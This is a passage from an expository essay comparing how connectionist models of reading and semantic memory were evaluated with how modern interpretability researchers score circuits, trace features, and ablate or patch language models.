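| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With the rest set to an average, the circuit's logit differences add up to 8.0 and the network's to 9.5, so the circuit recovers 84%. A researcher could also work out the percentage for each sentence first, which gives 75%, 70% and 300%, and then average them to get 148%. Other measures give different impressions again:

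| Measure | Rest set to an average | Rest copied |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences where the right name wins | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total for circuit ÷ total for network | 84% | 53% |
| Average of the three percentages | 148% | 67% |
| Average miss ÷ average for network | 37% | 47% |

The 84% is inflated because the circuit scores too low on two sentences and too high on the third, and these errors partly cancel.

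Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that real circuits have the same problem. They listed the methods of seven published studies, and no two were the same. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit and changed one choice at a time:

- Removing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, to a median well over 100%. This version is closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, because their circuit specifies connections.
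- Copying activity from a three-name sentence generally gave lower scores than using an average.
- Calculating that average from more sentences raised the score.
- The circuit did better on sentences where the right name came second than on those where it came first.
- Averaging the percentages gave a higher score than dividing one average by the other.

Scores for individual sentences also varied widely. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the network's own logit difference is close to zero. For other tasks, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit that produced 348% of the network's logit difference and another that produced 7%.

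Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do, as well as its score. If researchers set the missing activity to zero, the circuit must include whatever makes the network output a name at all. If they use an average over sentences with names, the average already supplies that information, and the circuit only has to select the right name. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny network compiled from a hand-written program, so its workings were known. One of its connections carried only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroyed information the program needed, but copying its activity from another input changed nothing, so it belongs to the circuit under the first method but not the second. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit on networks like this, but all three recovered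 it perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of ablation to search for the circuit and to define the correct one.

PDP modellers had similar freedom when they chose how to turn a network's error into a reading time. Interpretability researchers can at least rescore a circuit easily under every reasonable method and report the range. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) did something close to this by combining seven defensible choices of analysis. The evidence for the circuits did not hold across these choices, and the circuits were not interchangeable.

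### Comparing a circuit with chance

A score of 87% is also hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to do better than the full network as to do worse. Shi and colleagues allowed the probability to differ from 50% by up to 10 points.
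- Independence: with the circuit removed, how well the remaining network does on an input should be unrelated to how well the full network does on it.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have just added to the circuit, and which presumably does nothing.

They tested two circuits in networks compiled from programs and four that researchers had found in trained networks. Of these four, the induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, such as by adding "ley" to "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in code documentation. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

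| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits come from toy networks. Passing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes whenever the test detects no fault. A bad circuit would therefore pass if the test had too little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would miss a real fault.

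A circuit that fails these tests can still have some value. In a more lenient test, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole network. But they contained many unnecessary connections, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% from the first and half from the second with little loss of faithfulness.

### Several explanations that fit

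Random circuits are weak rivals because nobody chose them to match the network's output. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for strong rivals in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained on XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

The researchers first tried every possible circuit, running each as a separate network, and found 85 that always gave the right output. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both of its inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 0.9 when both are on. The unit computes OR if any activation above 0.3 counts as "on", and AND if only activations above 0.7 count. Both interpretations are consistent with the unit's behaviour, but they may lead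 to different interpretations of the units that follow. On average, each of the 85 circuits had 535.8 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

Researchers can also begin with an algorithm and look for units that carry out its steps. To test whether they have found them, they replace those units' activity with their activity from a run on a different input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This is a stricter test than matching outputs, because it checks what happens inside the network. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

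Méloux and colleagues counted the same algorithm in a different set of units as a separate explanation, so these totals are not counts of distinct algorithms. But two different algorithms did pass perfectly in one network, which is enough to show that the tests do not single out one algorithm. Testing more inputs would not have helped much, because XOR has only four, apart from the noise they added, and all 85 circuits were already right on all four.

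As the number of units in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. This supports the old advice in psychology to test a model on tasks other than the one it was built for, because fewer explanations fit a wider range of behaviour.

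The smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output can still leave out part of the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network in which two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. A alone and B alone are the smallest circuits that reproduce the output, but each leaves out half of the mechanism. Intervening on single units can show that these circuits are incomplete. When the input is on, turning A off in the circuit that contains only A turns the output off, but in the full network the output stays on because B is still on.

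Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If its purpose is to predict or control the network, several explanations may do equally well. This answer is reasonable for an engineer, but it does not help a researcher who claims to have found the algorithm the network uses, because two conflicting algorithms cannot both be the one it uses.

These were toy networks, and nobody can list every explanation of a large language model, but there is evidence of the same problem at larger scale. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found faithful, sparse circuits in language models that had different structures for the same task. The 2026 study itself tested every subset of small groups of neurons in pretrained models. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when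 it was high.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks across six tasks and five models. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical circuits. Two search methods applied to the same task produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks produced circuits with an overlap of 0.56, so a circuit's contents depended more on the search method than on the task. With that same method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits for other tasks did.

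### When two explanations are the same

Counting explanations requires a rule for when two of them are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this rule, Méloux and colleagues' two algorithms for XOR would count as different if some other network implemented only one of them.

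Nobody can check every network, so Sun and Toneva devised an approximate test for whether two networks share an interpretation. They make variants of each network by changing parts that should not matter for the task, then measure whether a variant's internal activity is closer to that of its parent or that of the other network. The score is 0 if the parent is always closer and 1 if each is closer half the time, in which case the test cannot tell the two networks apart.

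They tried the test on a task where they knew the answers, deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed four methods based on sorting and two based on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks that used the same method scored high. The sorting methods scored 0.43 with one another on average, and 0.01 with the counting methods. Comparing only the networks' answers would have missed these differences, because all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

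Sun and Toneva then turned to the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for it and the Pythia family of models another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. If this result holds up, researchers would have some justification for applying what they learn from a small model to a larger one. Green said PDP modellers could not justify the equivalent step from networks to people. However, Sun and Toneva relied on the published circuits to decide which parts of each model did not matter, so any mistake in those circuits would carry over into the variants. The test also compares networks without identifying what either of them does, so researchers cannot use it to choose between two proposed explanations of a single network.

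### Replacement models

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic took a different approach and built a second model to explain the first. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a language model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a network trained to produce the same outputs as those blocks from a small number of active "features", many of which people can interpret. The attention layers stay as they were. (Whether such features mean what their labels suggest is a separate problem.)

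The largest replacement for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, and its most probable next word matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only words that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out uninteresting cases. Excluding easy words probably lowered the score rather than raising it. Even so, a model that predicts a different word on half the prompts is a poor basis for explaining the original.

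Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They run the original model, measure the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP blocks' output at each layer and word, and add it back as a fixed number. They also hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

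This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right. Like the free weight in Massaro's argument, the corrections take whatever value makes the output match. But Ameisen and colleagues show each correction in their attribution graphs, which are diagrams drawn from the corrected model. It appears as an "error node" with no inputs, so a reader can see where the explanation stops. In one example, a user disguised a request for malware with odd capital letters and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

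Fixing the attention patterns also leaves part of the computation unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it correctly answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention.

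Because the corrected model always reproduces the original's output, it has to be tested on whether it responds to changes as the original does. Ameisen and colleagues used the graphs to predict how strongly one feature affects another, then suppressed the first feature in the original model and measured the result. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. In a broader comparison, a change had similar effects in the two models one layer later, but the differences grew over the following layers. Their case studies used coarser tests, in which they usually changed several related features at once, tried this at different layers and used the layer where the effect was largest. Choosing the layer this way makes it easier to confirm a proposed mechanism, much as it is easier to match children's errors if the modeller picks the best stretch of training afterwards.

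### Testing explanations on new inputs

Wang and colleagues could generate 100,000 sentences by filling in templates, whereas PDP modellers had needed experiments with people. With that many sentences, chance hardly affects the network's average score. But all the sentences came from the same 15 templates, so generating more of them would not show how the network performs on other kinds of sentences.

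New inputs test an explanation better when it makes a definite prediction about them. The indirect-object circuit works by detecting which name has appeared twice, so repeating both names should confuse the network. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary having a good day, so that both "Mary" and "John" appeared twice before the missing word. The network then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This is the kind of evidence Roberts and Pashler wanted, because the prediction could easily have failed. However, it supports the general idea of detecting repetition more than it supports the particular 26 heads. Wang and colleagues also concede that somebody could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

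*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested automatically discovered circuits on variations of the same task. One search on GPT-2 kept 5% of the network's connections. The circuit it found from ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness of just 0.07 on those sentences, where the full network would score 1, and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found from sentences with added filler scored higher on the two-person sentences, at 0.33. At this size, the search had not found a good circuit even for the sentences used to find it, so the circuit's failure on three-person sentences does not show that the network handles them by a different mechanism.

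## Damaging networks to imitate brain injury

PDP modellers compared their networks with patients as well as with healthy people. They "lesioned" a trained network by removing some of its units or connections, then checked whether its mistakes resembled those that follow brain injury. Such a match can seem stronger than an ordinary behavioural fit, because modellers train a reading network only on correct answers and nobody has adjusted its weights to produce a patient's errors. Plaut and Shallice (1993) described most such studies in *Deep Dyslexia* as attempts to validate a model independently, using findings that its builders had not designed it to explain.

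The strength of this evidence depends on what the modellers were free to choose. They designed the words and their meanings, and chose where, by what method and how severely to damage the network.

### One lesion, several kinds of error

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, make semantic errors when they read aloud, such as saying "ocean" when they see "river". Nearly all of them also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". Most earlier explanations assumed damage in several places at once, which made it hard to see why the two kinds of error almost always occur together.

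Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, showed that a single lesion could produce both. Their network learned to go from the spelling of a word to its meaning. It knew 40 short words, eight in each of five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. The parts of the network were:

- 28 letter units, each for one letter in one position.
- 40 intermediate units, which received activation from the letter units.
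- 68 meaning units, each for a feature that Hinton and Shallice had chosen by hand, such as "has legs" or "found on farms". A typical word had about 15 of these features.
- 60 clean-up units, which received activation from the meaning units and sent it back to them.

When the network reads "cat", the letter and intermediate units first produce a rough version of the meaning. The clean-up units then correct it over several steps until it settles into a stable pattern, called an attractor. The starting patterns that lead to an attractor make up its basin of attraction. "Cat" and "cot" look alike, so their rough meanings are similar, but the network gets both right as long as each rough meaning falls in the correct basin.

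After about 1,000 passes through the 40 words, the network got them all right. Hinton and Shallice then damaged one part at a time by removing random units or connections, or by adding random noise to the weights. The damaged network rarely produced an exact meaning, so they needed a rule for matching its output to a word. They measured the similarity between the output and each word's meaning on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They counted the closest word as the response if its similarity was above 0.8 and at least 0.05 higher than any other word's. Otherwise they recorded no response.

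They sorted the wrong answers into four types. If the word was "cat", then "cot" was a visual error, "dog" was semantic, "rat" was mixed because it is similar in both spelling and category, and "mug" was unrelated. Damage to almost any part of the network produced the first three types more often than chance would. Damage near the letters produced more visual errors and damage near the meanings more semantic ones, but even lesions to the clean-up connections caused some visual errors. Attractors may explain this, because a lesion that shifts the boundary between two basins can leave the usual rough meaning of "cat" in the basin of "cot".

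Plaut and Shallice later rebuilt the network and damaged it again. The table shows how its wrong answers divided between the four types.

| Connections removed | Visual | Mixed | Semantic | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to intermediate units | 30% | 37% | 25% | 9% |
| Intermediate to meaning units | 8% | 47% | 42% | 3% |
| Clean-up to meaning units | 6% | 61% | 33% | 0% |
| None (wrong words picked at random) | 30% | 6% | 12% | 52% |

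The share of visual errors in the second and third rows is well below the 30% in the last row. Visual errors in those two rows count as above chance only because Hinton and Shallice's test compared each type of error with the unrelated errors. The second row had over twice as many visual errors as unrelated ones, whereas random picking would give about half as many. But there were only about seven visual errors and three unrelated ones in 4,000 attempts. The mixed errors are better evidence that appearance mattered. Counting both mixed and visual errors, 55% of the wrong answers looked like the right word, compared with 36% for random picking.

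Hinton and Shallice also had reason to expect something like deep dyslexia when they designed their 1991 network. In 1986 Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski had removed single units from a smaller network that linked 20 words to their meanings. Only 1.4% of its responses were wrong, but 59% of those were the exact meaning of another word, and these words tended to resemble the right one in spelling or meaning. Nobody had trained either network to make these errors.

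### Which parts of the design mattered

Any of the specific features of Hinton and Shallice's network might have caused its errors, so Plaut and Shallice built five alternatives that learned the same 40 words. One had fewer units but every possible connection between layers, another cleaned up the activity before it reached the meaning units, and a third had no separate clean-up units. In all five, damage at every site produced visual, semantic and mixed errors, except at a few sites where it produced hardly any errors.

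They also used a second network to turn the meaning into a pronunciation, instead of determining the response by comparing the output with a list of known meanings. The mix of errors was much the same after this change, and also when they used a different learning method.

Some of the original findings turned out to be less general. Hinton and Shallice had reported more mixed errors than they would expect if visual and semantic similarity acted independently, but two of the five new designs did not show this. After one type of lesion, the 1991 network still got 75% of foods right but no more than 34% of any other category. The difference was statistically significant, and the network looked like a patient who had kept knowledge of food and lost everything else. A second copy with the same design, trained from different random weights, did not show this difference. A modeller who had trained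 only one copy could have published it as a discovery about how the brain organises knowledge.

The damaged networks also made far fewer errors than patients generally do, and usually gave no response at all. The highest error rate in the main comparison of designs was just over 30%, and most were far lower. Plaut and Shallice suggested that the gap was partly due to patients having a much larger vocabulary of possible wrong answers.

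Plaut and Shallice concluded that attractors were one of the properties responsible for the deep dyslexic pattern. But every network they tested had attractors, so their comparison could not show whether the errors required attractors. In *Are Attractors Necessary in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, Blanc, McAuley and Wiles (1997) trained a network without attractors on the same words. Activation passed through it once, from letters to meanings, with no feedback. Wherever they damaged this network, it still produced visual, semantic and mixed errors above chance. They concluded that similar patterns for similar words, together with damage to the mapping between them, were enough to produce these errors.

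Blanc and colleagues, however, used Hinton and Shallice's rule for choosing the response, which assigns a distorted meaning to the nearest known word. Attractors do the same thing inside the network, so they may still be needed to explain how a damaged system produces a complete wrong word without such a rule. Plaut and Shallice found some support for this, because their networks gave very few wrong answers when the damage came after the last set of attractors. But attractors are not needed to explain why the errors are a mix of visual and semantic ones, which was what Hinton and Shallice had set out to explain. Goldsmith had used these studies as an example of modellers finding the property behind a result, but the modellers were wrong to credit attractors with this mix of errors.

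### Losing knowledge of living things

Some patients lose most of their knowledge of living things but can still describe objects. One of them, JBR, identified 90% of pictures of nonliving things but only 6% of pictures of living things. JBR could explain what a briefcase was for but could not say what a parrot was. Other patients show the opposite pattern. VER, who had suffered a stroke, correctly matched spoken words to pictures for 86% of animals but only 63% of objects.

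Elizabeth Warrington and her colleagues had suggested that the brain stores visual knowledge separately from functional knowledge, rather than knowledge of living things separately from knowledge of nonliving things. People tell a leopard from other animals mainly by its appearance, and a desk from other furniture mainly by its use. Losing visual knowledge would therefore harm knowledge of animals more than knowledge of furniture.

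Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, first checked this assumption. They gave 42 students dictionary definitions and asked half the students to underline descriptions of what a thing looks like, and the other half to underline descriptions of what it does or is for. The students underlined 7.7 visual descriptions for every functional one for living things, and 1.4 for nonliving things. These results supported only half of the assumption, because visual descriptions were more common even for nonliving things.

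Farah and McClelland then built a network with 24 units for names, 24 for pictures, 60 for visual knowledge and 20 for functional knowledge. They invented ten living and ten nonliving things, each a random pattern of activity. Living things used an average of 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, while nonliving things used 9.4 visual and 6.7 functional units. The network learned to produce the name from the picture and the picture from the name. The table shows how often it was right after they destroyed most of one kind of unit.

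| Units destroyed | Living things | Nonliving things |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of visual units | 22% | 80% |
| 99% of visual units | 5% | 73% |
| 80% of functional units | 100% | 87% |
| 99% of functional units | 100% | 73% |

Damage to one kind of knowledge produced a deficit for one category, although no part of the network was reserved for either category. The result was the same in four other versions, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units. This refutes the claim that such deficits require separate stores for living and nonliving things. It is weaker evidence that the brain works like the network, because the result follows almost directly from the numbers of units that Farah and McClelland assigned. A living thing represented by 16 visual units and 2 functional ones loses most of its representation when the visual units are destroyed.

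Damaging only the visual units had a less predictable effect. The functional units also produced less accurate patterns, especially for living things. Units in this network support one another, and a living thing's two functional units get too little support once most of its visual units are gone. This may explain why patients like JBR also tend to do badly on questions about living things that have nothing to do with appearance, such as which animal provides wool. Their difficulty had seemed to count against Warrington's theory, since functional knowledge should survive the loss of visual knowledge. Farah and McClelland had not added anything to the network to produce this effect, so it deserves more weight than the overall deficit for living things.

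Other networks can produce similar deficits for different reasons. In 1998 Devlin, Gonnerman, Andersen and Mark Seidenberg described a network whose deficits depended mainly on which features tend to occur together. Either localised or widespread damage could produce these deficits. Some patients also don't fit the theory that divides knowledge into visual and functional. According to *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024), a 2003 review by Alfonso Caramazza and Bradford Mahon described patients whose deficits the theory could not explain or who showed the opposite of what it predicted.

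### What a double dissociation was supposed to prove

JBR and VER form a double dissociation, because each has lost more of what the other has kept. Neuropsychologists commonly took this pattern as evidence of two separate mental modules. One patient would not be enough, because the impaired ability might simply be more demanding. Someone with a bad knee, for example, may be able to walk but not run, even though both use the same knee. A second patient with the opposite problem seems to rule out this explanation.

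In a well-known example from reading, a patient called KT could read every regular word and every invented word in a test, but only 47% of irregular words. Another patient, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Dual-route theorists thought KT had lost the store of whole words and WB had lost the rules for turning letters into sounds.

Inferring separate systems from a double dissociation is not valid as a general rule. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, compares it to studying digestion by asking people about their allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another the reverse. Nearly all of the digestive system is the same for both foods, and a tiny difference somewhere in it is enough to produce this pattern.

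Differences in severity can produce a similar illusion. Suppose that two tasks depend on the same network, but performance on the first collapses suddenly as damage increases while performance on the second declines steadily:

| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with mild damage | 95% | 70% |
| Patient with severe damage | 10% | 30% |

One patient does better on the first task than on the second, and the other patient shows the reverse, although both have the same kind of damage to the same system. Researchers can guard against such cases by requiring each patient to do better than the other on one of the tasks. This pair would fail that requirement because the patient with mild damage does better on both.

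### Networks that are too small

Connectionist models let researchers test directly whether a double dissociation implies separate modules, by damaging a network that had no modules and looking for one. Charles Wood in 1978 and Giuseppe Sartori in 1988 both found double dissociations in very small networks. John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in 1995 that these results were artefacts of the networks' small size.

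Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, later explained the problem in terms of how much each hidden unit contributes to an output unit's total input:

share of one hidden unit = (weight × activation of that unit) / (total input to the output unit)

Suppose the hidden units' contributions to an output total 5, and the output is right as long as the total stays above 2.2. If 100 units contribute 0.05 each, a modeller can remove any ten of them and the total is still 4.5. If three units contribute 8, −6 and 3, removing the first brings the total down to −3 and the output is wrong. The first unit then behaves like a small module, and which words the network loses depends on which unit the modeller removes. Bullinaria found many such large contributions in a network with 30 hidden units and very few in one with 100. He estimated that a modeller may need tens or even hundreds of times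 as many hidden units as the task requires to avoid them.

In larger networks, Bullinaria and Chater found only single dissociations, in which regular items survived damage better than irregular ones. Because regular items reinforce one another in training, their totals end up further from the point where the output would change. Damage tends to shrink all the totals, and the items closest to that point fail first. This accounts for patients like KT but not patients like WB.

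Virginia Marchman seemed to find the reverse in 1993. She damaged a network that formed past tenses, and it lost regular verbs more easily than irregular ones. But the irregular verbs had appeared up to 15 times as often in training as the regular ones, and frequent items also resist damage. Bullinaria argued that Marchman had mistaken an effect of frequency for one of regularity.

### Concrete and abstract words

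*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) posed a stronger challenge. Most people with deep dyslexia read concrete words better than abstract ones. For example, patient PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. One known exception, CAV, read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Plaut analysed a network that could imitate both patterns.

*Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1991) had described this network four years earlier. The network learned 20 pairs of words that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact", and pronounced them by way of their meanings. The concrete words had 18.2 features of meaning on average and the abstract words had 4.7. The clean-up units were more useful for concrete words because features can fill in for one another when there are many. Abstract words depended more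 on the direct path from letters to meaning. Damage to that path therefore hurt abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up units hurt concrete words more.

Plaut argued that this was a double dissociation in a network with no separable components. Bullinaria replied that the two sites clearly do different jobs, so the disagreement was mostly about whether to call them modules. He was right that the result does not contradict his work with Chater, in which they looked for opposite deficits within a single uniform layer. But Plaut's main point holds whether or not the sites are called modules. Neuropsychologists would have inferred from PW and CAV that people have separate systems for concrete and abstract words, and the network does not have separate systems for them.

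Bullinaria also weakened his own earlier claim. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, and found he could get almost any dissociation he wanted by adjusting how often the irregular items appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often as the regular ones, light damage mostly destroyed regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones. By combining two levels of damage with two ways of inflicting it, he got a full double dissociation in a network with no modules. The balance had to be precise, but he pointed out that irregular words in real languages tend to be frequent, so similar effects could occur in people.

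McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, produced another double dissociation by interfering with learning. They trained a single network on regular and irregular past tenses. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it learned 75% of the regular forms and 22% of the irregular ones. When they kept the connections but hid the regular ending 60% of the time, as if a child could not hear the "-ed", it learned 38% of the regular forms and 97% of the irregular ones. The network had no separate parts for the two kinds of verb, although the second deficit came from its training input, not from damage.

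### Picking the striking cases

Plaut's two sites differed on average over many lesions, but according to Malharin and colleagues, an individual lesion at either site could produce either deficit, depending on which connections happened to be lost. Plaut saw this as a warning about research on single patients, since two patients with equally severe damage in the same place could show opposite patterns.

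Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett made a similar argument in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000). They damaged a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and described its apparent double dissociations as the two tails of a bell curve. If most damaged networks are about equally bad at two tasks, a few will by chance be much worse at one of them. Neuropsychologists are more likely to write about patients with striking deficits, so published cases may overrepresent the tails.

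Malharin and colleagues showed how this might happen in an even simpler network, which they called "flat" because it had no hidden units. Letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which also connected to one another. They trained ten copies on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, then randomly damaged ten duplicates of each to create 100 simulated patients. When they removed connections from letters to meanings, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. When they removed connections among the meaning units, only concrete words were disproportionately impaired.

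Malharin and colleagues concluded that double dissociations can arise from damage to a single set of connections. They used the term loosely, since they did not require a minimum difference between the two kinds of word. Their measure may also have contributed to the second result. They scored each word by the distance between the network's output and the correct meaning, and a word with more features can be further from it. If every meaning unit were inactive, a concrete word with 18.2 features would score about 4.3 and an abstract word with 4.7 features about 2.2, so the concrete word would look worse even though the network had lost both completely.

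Patients can still provide useful evidence. Chater argued that even a single dissociation can be informative if a whole class of models cannot reproduce it. For example, Bullinaria's single-route reading networks could imitate KT, but they could not imitate WB by losing the ability to read invented words while still reading real ones. Such a failure is more informative than another successful imitation because it does not depend on finding the right place to damage.

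### Choosing the damage

Hinton and Shallice's main result is convincing partly because almost any lesion produced the mix of errors, which left them little room to pick a lesion that fit. The match to CAV, however, required severe damage at one particular site. A modeller who tries several sites, several methods and ten levels of severity has many chances to find a network that resembles a given patient, and a reader who sees only the best match cannot tell how many attempts failed.

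The way modellers damage a network can affect which impairments it shows, though most had assumed that the choice made no difference. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, identified five common methods: cutting connections, removing units, adding noise to the weights, adding noise to the units' activity, and shrinking all the weights by the same factor. In 2007, Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used the difference between two of these methods to explain why two brain diseases affect knowledge differently. In their network, cutting connections impaired naming in general, while adding noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more than that of man-made objects.

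Guest and colleagues tried to replicate this with two sets of training items, both from the same research group. They got the same result with one set, but with the other, cutting connections impaired the naming of man-made objects more than the naming of animals. They traced the difference to statistical properties of the items, such as how many features each kind of thing had. The original explanation attributed the contrast between the diseases to the type of damage, but the model's result also depended on the choice of training items.

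In a second network, which modelled routine sequences of actions, Guest and colleagues found that four of the five methods had equivalent effects, while shrinking the weights had a different one. Modellers therefore cannot assume they know whether the method matters, and have to test several methods on each network before linking one to a disease.

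## Ablating and patching modern networks

Interpretability researchers also damage networks, but to explain the networks themselves. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that these researchers are in almost the opposite position to most scientists who study causes. They have complete access to the network, but it has a huge number of parameters with no obvious meaning. Their experiments are therefore easy to run but hard to interpret.

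### Replacing a part's activity

To ablate a part of a network, researchers replace its activity and let the rest of the network run. As with circuits, the result depends on what they put in its place. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two parts. Part A is always 4, and part B copies the input, which is 1, 3 or 5 equally often. When the input is 3, the output is 4 + 3 = 7. There are three common ways to ablate either part:

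- Zero ablation sets its activity to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, which is 4 for A and 3 for B.
- Resample ablation sets it to its activity on another input, usually a random one.

| Output when the input is 3 | Ablating A | Ablating B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 3 | 4 |
| Mean ablation | 7 | 7 |
| Resample ablation, from an input of 5 | 7 | 9 |

A looks important only under zero ablation. The output depends on A's 4, but that 4 carries no information about the input. B looks unimportant under mean ablation only because 3 happens to be the average. If the input were 5, mean ablation would lower the output from 9 to 7.

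Activation patching makes the same kind of replacement as resample ablation, but the researcher chooses two inputs that differ in a known way and predicts the new output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activity of one part.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but give that part its stored activity.
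3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

The direction of copying can also change the conclusion. Suppose that two parts, C and D, each detect the Eiffel Tower, and either is enough to produce "Paris". Copying C's activity from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run tests whether C is enough to produce "Paris". It is, so C looks important. Copying C's activity from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether "Paris" requires C. The answer stays the same because D still detects the tower, so C looks unimportant.

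### From an effect to a mechanism

If ablating a part of a network changes the output, the change by itself supports only the claim that the part matters. Researchers may also conclude that the part does a particular job, or that the job is located there, but those claims need further evidence. For example, switching off a library's electricity at night stops people from reading, but only because they need light to read.

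Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose five principles for moving from such effects to mechanisms:

- Treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons, features or circuits, as a hypothesis.
- Distinguish information that is present in the network from information the network uses.
- Distinguish whether a part has an effect from what the part does.
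- Distinguish what each part does from how the parts depend on one another.
- Find out what stays the same across conditions, such as different tasks or training runs, and then reconsider the choice of what to study.

They add that all of these inferences depend on the method of measurement, as the small example with A and B shows.

Hu and colleagues use zebra finches to illustrate that silencing a brain region can affect a behavior even if producing that behavior is not the region's job. Suddenly silencing a region involved in song disrupts singing at once. If the region is permanently damaged, the birds sing badly for a while and then recover. If the song could come only from this region, permanent damage should be at least as harmful as temporary silencing. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits that normally receive signals from the region, so its effect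 does not isolate what the region itself does.

Ablation in a language model is more like sudden silencing than permanent damage, because the weights stay fixed and the rest of the network cannot relearn. To imitate permanent damage, researchers would have to keep the part ablated and continue training. A recovery would still be ambiguous, because the part might never have done the job or other parts might have learned to do it.

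Combining interventions can resolve some of these ambiguities. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment on mice preparing to move, when neurons on both sides of a motor region are active. After researchers briefly silenced one side, the usual activity soon returned, but after they silenced both, it did not return before the movement was due. Either side could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing just one side would have shown that the activity can recover, but not that the recovery depends on the other side.

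### Units that respond to language

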